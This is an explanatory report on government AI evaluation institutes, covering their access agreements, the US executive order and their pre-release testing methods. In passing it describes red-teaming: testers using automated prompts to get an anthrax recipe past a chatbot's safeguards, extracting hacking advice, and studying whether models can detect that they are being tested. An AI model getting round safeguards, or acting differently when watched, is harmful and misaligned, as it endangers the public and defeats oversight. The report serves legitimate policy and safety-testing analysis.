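# The role of national AI evaluation bodies in pre-market testing of general-purpose models

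## What national AI evaluation bodies are and how a model reaches the market

National AI evaluation bodies are government-backed institutes that test powerful AI models, often before public release. The United Kingdom created its institute in November 2023, and the United States, France, Japan and several other countries have since set up their own. Their names vary (safety institute, security institute, standards centre), but in each case a government pays technical staff to find out what a model can do, rather than rely on the developer's account. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

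These bodies deal mainly with general-purpose models. A single trained network can write software, answer questions about chemistry and run a customer-service desk, and companies build it into many different products. This breadth makes it harder to test than most things governments check. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car testing, in which the US road-safety regulator crashes vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. People roughly agree on what a crash is, but the evaluator of a general-purpose model first has to work out which harms are plausible and by what steps the model could contribute to them.

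### Models, systems and the meaning of a test result

A model is a trained network, and a system is the product built on it, which adds standing instructions, filters, search tools and an interface. ChatGPT is a system, and the network that produces its answers is a model. EU law regulates the two differently, and the distinction also affects testing. A dangerous ability is in the model, while some of the safeguards that keep users away from it are in the system. Evaluators may have to get round those safeguards to measure the ability. To find out how well the public is protected, they leave the safeguards on and attack them. When The New York Times visited the British institute in May 2026, four experts there were attacking a chatbot's safeguards. They asked it for the ingredients of anthrax, and when it refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it produced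 a recipe.

A system can also change while the model inside it stays the same. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early essay from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the examples of a developer connecting the model to web search, letting it take in longer documents, or offering customers a way to train it further. Any of these changes can add abilities that an earlier test didn't measure.

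Evaluating, certifying and regulating are different activities, though public debate often confuses them. Evaluating means measuring. For example, in spring 2026 the British institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. That result shows what the models can do, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should sell them. Certifying means giving an assurance that a product meets some requirement. In their early essay, the institute's staff wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certificates of safety. Regulating means making rules and enforcing them, with legal powers to demand information, impose penalties or take a product off sale. However good they are at evaluating, the institutes described here usually have no authority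 to certify or regulate.

### From training to release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and an outside body could in principle test it at each one.

A model's path to market begins with training, in which the developer runs very large amounts of data through a network on specialised chips. The British institute's early essay proposes testing a model when it overtakes the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, which can happen before training ends. However, the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained.

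Next, the developer's own staff can use the model internally while nobody outside the company has access to it. Testing timed to the release date misses this period, and it misses the model altogether if the company never releases it. British law also does little to cover internal use. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps it wants closed.

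Many developers then give early access to chosen partners, such as security firms or large customers. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order concerns only models with advanced cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified benchmark. Tying the period to partner access is sensible, since outside companies have the model from that point. But 30 days is not long. By the British institute's early estimates, a light, automated round of tests takes one to two weeks including the write-up, and the most intensive testing takes several weeks. If a long test found a serious problem,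 the developer would have little time to fix it.

In this report, a pre-release test is one made before anyone outside the developer and its chosen partners can use the model. The definition mentions partners to cover cases such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. By then the public knew about the model and a few outsiders could use it, but the test still counts as pre-release because those outsiders were chosen partners.

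Public release usually means that anyone can use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the developer can still alter the model or switch it off. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download. This is irreversible in practice. It also means that a government laboratory can test the model without the developer having to grant access. The American body has tested Chinese models this way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Such a test can warn users and inform policy, but it comes too late to affect the release.

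EU law defines "placing on the market" as the first time a model or system is made available on the Union market. This may happen after the model has been released elsewhere. If a company launches a model in the United States in March and in Europe in May, a test in April comes after release but before placing on the EU market.

There are reasons to keep testing a model after its release. Besides changes to the product, the British institute's essay cites advances made by other people. Someone may publish a better way of running a model as an agent, meaning a program that carries out long tasks by itself, or a new way to get past safeguards. Users can then do more with the same model, so an earlier test result may understate the risk.

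### How the institutes arose and why their names keep changing

The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that the technology was accelerating and that the pace had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department under President Biden, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. The two institutes soon signed a memorandum of understanding and began working on joint tests. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a significant role in defining thresholds for unacceptable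 risk.

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Trump administration also renamed its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI's revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

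The American centre has since changed its name again. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 12 October 2026). Documents from before the autumn of 2026 use the name CAISI.

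Britain's institute apparently changed its work little when it changed its name. Before the renaming, it listed chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and safeguards as its priorities. In May 2026 The New York Times found it working on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, and also studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them. The American body has changed more. CAISI's published tasks still include evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but NIST now also expects it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Defending American products against foreign rules could conflict with its job of evaluating them.

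The American centre has also lost two directors since April 2026. The first lasted only days and the second resigned after a few months, leaving the head of its parent institute as acting director. According to ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could now shape or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

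### The main bodies compared

The table covers the four bodies that matter most for later chapters. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes Britain's legal position. LNE (2025), the French national testing laboratory and a member of the French institute, describes that institute.

| Body | Host | Founded | Staff or budget | Can it compel access or stop a release? | Source |
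|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK central government | November 2023 | About 100 staff; £360 million in government backing | No; it depends on developers' goodwill | The New York Times; Cavanaugh and Camilleri |
| US CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Under President Biden; renamed in 2025 and 2026 | $10 million a year | No; its agreements with developers are voluntary | ABC News; NIST |
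| France's INESIA | No legal entity of its own; the defence and security secretariat and the enterprise directorate lead four member organisations | 31 January 2025 | Draws on its members | Neither power is among its three stated missions | LNE; Wählisch |
| Germany's DE-AISI | Four cities were competing for the seat in September 2026 | Decided in June 2026 | Draws on the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency | Mandate unsettled in September 2026 | Wählisch |

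The two budget figures are not directly comparable, because the British £360 million (about $480 million) must cover several years. ABC News puts the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make that annual budget roughly $80 million. The gap is still striking, given that most of the companies whose models these bodies test are American.

Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea had institutes before France did. LNE lists all five as members of the international network that France joined in early 2025. India has also formed an institute. Australia opened one in 2026, a year after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled there to meet government leaders.

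The British entry in the column on powers could change. In October 2026 ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later the Commons committee listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of a power to stop. Yet in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. These positions may be compatible, since a power to inspect when ministers see fit differs from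 a duty to test every advanced model, but they hardly amount to a settled policy.

The United States is moving more clearly toward voluntary testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that year. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not judge what developers had agreed to.

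### Four roles for an evaluation body

National AI evaluation bodies are most familiar as testers. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the institute independently tests leading systems before and after deployment and gives developers the results so they can strengthen their safeguards. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company then does enough about a gap, because the institute keeps much of its research private.

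An evaluation body can also develop methods for others to use. The British institute built Inspect, a free software framework for writing and running model tests, and safety non-profits in other countries have adopted its tools. According to NIST's news page, CAISSI is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI with a given task. The centre continues this work although it has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, which Congress began asking about in August. Methods are politically easier to publish than findings about a named company's product, and they may stay useful longer because each finding concerns a model that its developer will soon replace.

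As an adviser, the body helps officials who have powers it lacks. Supporting regulation is one of INESIA's three missions. In the United States, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. The agency can decline to buy a model, so test results can have some practical effect without any new law, even though the agency is not a regulator.

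In the last role, the body would test models on behalf of a regulator, and the results could serve as evidence for a legal decision about a model. The obvious candidate for a partner is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, since it has powers to enforce the EU's AI Act and needs people who can test. The role would fit poorly with how the institutes work now. The British one describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers and gets models because they choose to share them. Wählisch observes that an institute in this position has a reason not to criticise a company too forcefully. A company that expected the results to be used in enforcement would also have a reason to withhold anything the law did not require it to share. Germany is still designing its institute and has to decide whether to give it this role. Bitkom,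 the country's digital industry association, has already asked for a narrow research mandate with no part in regulation.

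## How evaluation bodies get access to unreleased models

A national evaluation body that cannot demand a model has to persuade the developer to share it. The two sides usually sign a voluntary standing agreement before any particular test, so that they don't have to negotiate secrecy and access in the busy weeks before a launch. The main exception to voluntary access is the EU, where the law lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model.

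### What the two sides exchange

In the United States, CAISI (CAISSI since the autumn of 2026) handles these agreements for the government. Its 2025 mandate covers agreements with "private sector AI developers and evaluators", according to SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy. The evaluators include firms that build tests, such as Scale AI, which has had a joint research agreement with the centre since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product of that agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject, and Scale provided the capacity to build the test.

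An agreement with a test builder gives the government questions, but the government also needs access to models. The simplest way for a developer to provide it is to give testers early access to the programming interface that customers will later use. The testers send in questions and read the answers, while the model stays on the developer's computers. This requires little from either side, but the questions pass through the developer's computers. Secrecy matters because, as Scale's policy head Max Fenkell told FedScoop, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a good score may no longer show general ability. It matters even more when the questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026, states that the centre's agreements support testing in classified environments, but does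 not explain how a developer's model gets into one.

According to NIST, developers also "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Testers can then measure dangerous abilities without first having to get around refusals. Outsiders can't easily make such a version of a closed model without the developer's help. A useful agreement also covers the ordinary version, so that testers can evaluate its safeguards.

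Documents seem to be harder to get, and the British institute still works without information about how the leading models are trained. This handicaps testers because, for instance, they can't rule out that a model has already seen the test questions if they don't know what was in its training data.

The model's weights are the most sensitive item. A body that held them could run the model on its own machines without the developer watching, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. But a thief who copied them would have the model permanently. NIST's announcement doesn't mention weights, and neither does the June 2026 executive order, which uses only the looser word "access". Even without weights, government files on unreleased models are worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress,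 warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive model details and data on cyber threats.

In return, the developer gets testing by experts who may know things its own staff don't. Evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who specialise in AI and national security. A company that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a weapon can't easily hire that expertise. The developer also gets a single point of contact in the federal government. It may benefit politically too, since companies that want to avoid compulsory testing have an interest in showing that voluntary testing works.

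### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

The centre announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST was to receive access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service, which quotes this term, notes that the agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The public could therefore learn a result only if NIST or the company chose to publish it.

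The arrangement survived the change of president in 2025, perhaps narrowly. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement with the institute by that March, while his government cost-cutting drive was threatening the institute's future. Most staff were on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. Axios attributes the institute's survival until then to its technical expertise, pushback from Congress and general support in the technology industry.

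On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop advanced models, were not among them. NIST had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies those partnerships as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the announcement "a sharp change" for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

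NIST also stated that the centre had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The preceding sentence in the announcement covers tests before release, assessments after it and "other research", so the number of pre-release tests could be well below 40. Even so, 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements would be about two a month, a fast pace for such a small centre. Many of them were probably narrow or largely automated. NIST did not break the total down by company or say how many evaluations led a developer to change something.

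The legal basis for these arrangements is weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, including its management of the voluntary agreements. A commerce secretary who lost interest could presumably reassign the work without asking Congress.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump opened another route to unreleased models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 puts departments other than Commerce in charge of access.

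| Task | Who must carry it out | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The treasury secretary; the secretary of war, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); the homeland security secretary, through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science and technology assistant; the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
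| Determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director; the science and technology assistant; the director of CISA; other War Department representatives as appropriate |

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore has input on the section as a whole but makes no decisions under it. The NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST about the threshold, and the order never mentions CAISI, which by then had agreements with five leading developers. Officials could still ask CAISI to do the technical work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves unclear the appropriate roles for tasks such as benchmarking. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models before release and how much the public sees.

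Clause (a) calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models and for a threshold above which a model counts as covered. If the test questions are classified, developers can't train models on them, and foreign intelligence services can't learn from them which capabilities worry the US government. But outside scientists can't check whether the benchmark is sound. A developer may also not know in advance whether its model is covered, although the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the clause addresses only cyber capabilities, it would exclude a model with alarming abilities in biology and ordinary ones in hacking, whereas CAISI's agreements cover national-security risks more broadly.

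The White House text leaves some doubt about who decides whether a particular model meets the designation. It has the NSA director determine the threshold, then lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether their models meet the designation. This may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets the threshold on a secret test largely controls which models exceed it.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework that the agencies were to design with developers. It has three parts, and each starts with something the developer does:

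- The developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one. If it doesn't ask, nothing in the clause triggers a check.
- It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Thirty days is a ceiling with no floor beneath it, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the wording. The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
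- It can work with the government to select the trusted partners who get the model early.

Giving partners early access serves a defensive purpose. If a model can find security flaws in widely used software, operators of critical infrastructure have reason to want it before attackers get it. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But clause (b) also gives the government a part in choosing which companies receive a valuable product first, which favours those companies commercially.

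Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, argues that the president couldn't have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would probably block any attempt. However, clause (c) governs only how section 3 is read, and another part of the order preserves whatever powers departments already have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

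### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete the framework. Two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that they had met it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia. Only companies that took part in the process were to see the details.

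Benchmarks can reasonably be kept secret, but it is harder to justify secrecy about the review procedure, such as which models count, how long a review lasts and who may see the results. Companies that have read these rules can plan launches around them, which gives them an advantage over newcomers who haven't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this complaint and reports that a coalition from left and right wants the text published. She also notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. This omission is odd because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for these models.

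Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the group sued four government offices on 1 September to enforce a freedom-of-information request about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September.

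The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) reviewed it in *The Many Open Questions*. He could not establish which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September the president had added another voluntary scheme, a safety pact under which he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

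### How voluntary American access still is

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to Fable. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that these steps turned the voluntary framework into a de facto licensing system. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that the government could now threaten any developer with the same treatment, in secret and without a statute written for the purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes the order as, in practice, an involuntary regime of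 licensing or preapproval.

Calling this "licensing" goes beyond the available evidence. OpenAI agreed to a request, whereas a licence is a legal requirement. Because the framework is hidden, it is also impossible to tell whether it penalises developers that stay out. But the critics are right that the incentives have changed. Before June 2026, a developer that declined to share a model risked little more than bad publicity. Now it has to consider that the government might restrict the model after launch, when a restriction would do far more damage.

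This could both help and hinder CAISI's access to models. Developers have more reason to cooperate with the US government than they had in 2024, which should mean more access. But CAISI is part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, which imposed the controls and says that CAISI regularly works with BIS, the bureau that administers them. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards, and sees it do something alarming, may reasonably wonder who else in the department will hear about it. Some companies could respond by volunteering less while still complying with formal requests.

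### Britain's reliance on invitation

The British institute also depends on invitations, and its government has less leverage because most of the companies whose models the institute wants to test are American. But the institute can offer skilled testers, and it has far more money than the American centre. A company about to launch a product has good reason to let experts attack it first, because others will attack it after the launch.

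Claude Mythos is the best evidence that voluntary access works. Anthropic was not obliged to share the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, yet it did so while keeping the model from the public. A legal power could hardly have produced a better result. However, Anthropic cooperated willingly, so the case is weak evidence of what the institute could get from a company that had something to hide.

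British access may now also depend on the US government. Under section 3, developers can choose their trusted partners together with the US government, and a foreign institute that receives an unreleased model might count as a partner. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and the British government did not respond to its questions. If the framework gives American officials influence over the choice, the British institute could lose access to a model that the developer was willing to share.

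These weaknesses explain why ministers have explored a power to inspect AI companies and why they hesitate. Britain is a modest market for the developers, so the business secretary's fear of losing access to their models is serious, though companies lobbying against a law also have an interest in encouraging that fear.

### What dependence does to criticism

Wählisch observed that a body that needs a developer's consent for access to the next model has a reason to be gentle about the current one. The developer can punish an awkward report without ending the agreement, by delivering the next model a week later than usual or sending only the ordinary version with its safeguards on. Staff who foresee this may choose milder words or leave out a result without being asked. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the first American agreements made no provision for publishing and the British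 institute keeps much of its research private.

The American centre has also depended on developers for political support. Industry backing helped it through the cuts of 2025, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Companies may simply find the tests useful, but an inspector is in an uncomfortable position when it owes part of its budget to lobbying by the firms it inspects.

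The British record is somewhat reassuring. The institute has let journalists watch its staff break a chatbot's safeguards, and it promptly published its findings on Mythos. But Mythos was a weak test of its independence, because Anthropic itself had announced that the model was dangerous and the institute's tests supported the company's account. A finding that a developer's safety claims were wrong, published just before that developer had to decide whether to share its next model, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

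Gizmodo relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that US administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the June order. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised such reports in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director and the White House's head of science policy. If the reports are accurate, a legal right to access models wouldn't have prevented the pause. Protecting CAISI's findings would take a duty to publish, or a director whom the White House can't easily remove.

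Defenders of voluntary access reply that testers get more through trust than they would through compulsion. A legal demand has to specify what the company must hand over, and its lawyers can then supply only that. Much of what testers need is hard to specify in advance, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, an engineer who can explain why a test keeps failing, or an early warning that a new model is unusually strong. NIST's experience with altered models supports this argument. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, adds a political reason for leaving the work with CAISI. It endorses a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It argues that a compulsory checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power", though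 the events of June suggest that a voluntary scheme can become one too.

The reply is persuasive about the depth of access but weak on which models are covered. NIST says developers "frequently" provide altered models, so presumably they sometimes don't, and it doesn't identify the exceptions. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. A company with a worrying model and a tight launch date has the most reason to decline. Bills in Congress would close this gap by making some tests mandatory. Even willing companies may not share everything. The British institute lacks information about training, and a power to demand documents would help it get more.

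A government could combine the two approaches, relying on cooperation in normal cases and keeping a legal power to compel access when a company refuses. This seems better than either approach alone, provided the power doesn't lead developers to treat every voluntary test as the start of an investigation. They would be less likely to do so if the law limited the power to cases of refusal and kept voluntary test results out of penalty proceedings. But if those results were excluded, a regulator might have to repeat a test before it could act on a dangerous result.

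## How a model is tested before release

When a developer agrees to share an unreleased model, testers may have it for only a week or two before launch. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore does as much as it can in advance, including drafting the report. Once the model arrives, its staff set it up to perform at its best, run automated tasks and, if the scores look worrying, bring in experts to test it by hand. They also attack the model's safeguards, and they have to tell the developer what they found early enough for it to make changes.

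The British and American institutes published an early joint pre-release evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. AISI lists a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, a month later. AISI's essay on early lessons, from the same autumn, describes the procedure in detail. AISI's 2026 tests follow much the same outline but use far harder tasks.

### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

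A test starts from a specific route to harm, such as a model taking over a small company's network once someone has given it a way in. Engineers can build that scenario and have the model attempt it, whereas "the model could help hackers" is too vague to test. Working out these routes requires specialists in weapons, crime or hacking, who sometimes use secret information about real attackers, but it doesn't require access to the model.

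For each route, the AI Security Institute aims to define a capability threshold, such as an ability that would remove an obstacle now holding attackers back, and to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing it. Otherwise, testers who see an alarming score just before a launch could persuade themselves to raise the threshold. In 2024 the institute described this work as a long-term goal.

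The threat also determines whose behaviour the test should imitate. If the concern is misuse by inexperienced people, testers can take prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and a model, because an expert's skilful prompts would not measure what a novice could do with it. Other threats, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are too dangerous to test directly. For these, testers choose harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills and ask specialists whether the tasks are similar enough.

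Hacking is easier to imitate, because engineers can build a real network and let the model attack it. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can score the result, since the model either finds the text or doesn't. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must chain together many steps to attack a simulated network. The ease of testing hacking is probably one reason the most detailed published results concern it. Another is that publishing a detailed account of a biology test could be dangerous.

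Before the model arrives, AISI staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the comparisons they will make and the kinds of claims they expect to report. Research directors and outside advisers can then review the plan without the pressure of a launch date. Staff choose the final prompts and settings later, because these depend on how the model behaves.

### Getting the model to do its best

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers set it up badly. To rule out bad setup, AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, alongside the version planned for release. It also asks to switch filters on and off and to train the model further. The British and American institutes tested GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. According to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, each institute received two versions, one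 representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer requests.

A model's refusals can limit testing even when the developer's content filters are off. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5's biology skills from 2 to 9 April with the filters off, but the model still often refused. On one set of tasks, it refused often enough to limit SecureBio's analysis.

Engineers then build a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, read the results, manage files and recover from errors. They try different prompts and settings, and may train the model on similar tasks. They have to develop this setup on one set of tasks and test the model on another, or they would be tuning the setup to the test. Regular talks with the developer's engineers save time, since those engineers already know which setups work and can share their own results for comparison. The testers ask the developer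 not to log their questions, so that the test stays private.

The score also depends on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the model is allowed to read and write. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over several years, and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's test, so its published score is closer to a minimum than a maximum, and a criminal group that could pay for more tokens could get better results. AISI has also found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to be improving, so no single limit suits every purpose.

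### From automated tasks to expert probing

AISI's plan has three rounds of testing, each deeper than the last, and a surprising or concerning result in one round triggers the next. The table lists the institute's 2024 estimates of how long each round takes, along with the access and staff it requires.

| Stage | Access to the model | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats, writing tasks, drafting the report | None | Subject specialists, engineers, reviewers | Finished before access starts |
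| Light round: automated tasks | Use of the model through a programming interface | Engineers | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and write-up |
| Standard round: tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | Release version and helpful-only version; control of filters; further training | Engineers, safeguard testers, a few subject experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated round: full expert probing, sometimes trials with human participants | Both versions, with the same controls | A larger group of subject experts; recruited participants for trials | Several weeks |

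The three rounds could take well over a month if run one after another, longer than the 30-day American window. Worrying models need the most testing, so their tests are the most likely to be unfinished when the window closes.

In the light round, the model answers hundreds of questions and attempts practical tasks. A second model marks the open-ended answers against a scoring guide written by experts, and staff check its marks against human ones. Automation lets a small team cover many subjects quickly, but the tests don't reflect how people use models. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated results alone.

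Expert probing is closer to real use. A specialist may work through the steps of a particular crime and see how much the model helps with each, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This takes many hours of work by specialists, who are scarce, and the institute usually tests each scenario only once. Trials with human participants take even longer. They compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, and are the most direct way to find out whether the model gives people any additional help.

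The American centre's results for GPT-5.5 show why testers want both automated tests and expert probing. The model outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT models in the centre's automated cyber tests. But the centre's experts, who probed its ability to find flaws, exploit them and choose targets, saw only a marginal gain over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. A reader who saw only the automated scores would probably have expected a larger gain.

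### Comparing the results and the 2026 cases

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The useful human comparison is with people as skilled as the attacker being considered, whether amateur or expert. Testers have to decide how much time to give the human volunteers, whether to let them search the internet and how to keep them motivated. Earlier models are easier to compare with because testers can run them on the same tasks in advance. Even then, a new model may look better partly because the testers spent more effort setting it up.

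The British test of Claude Mythos Preview used both comparisons. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then ran it ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished three times and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows whether models that never finish are getting closer, which a pass-or-fail result would hide.

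Mythos Preview did not complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems. Neither range had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk.

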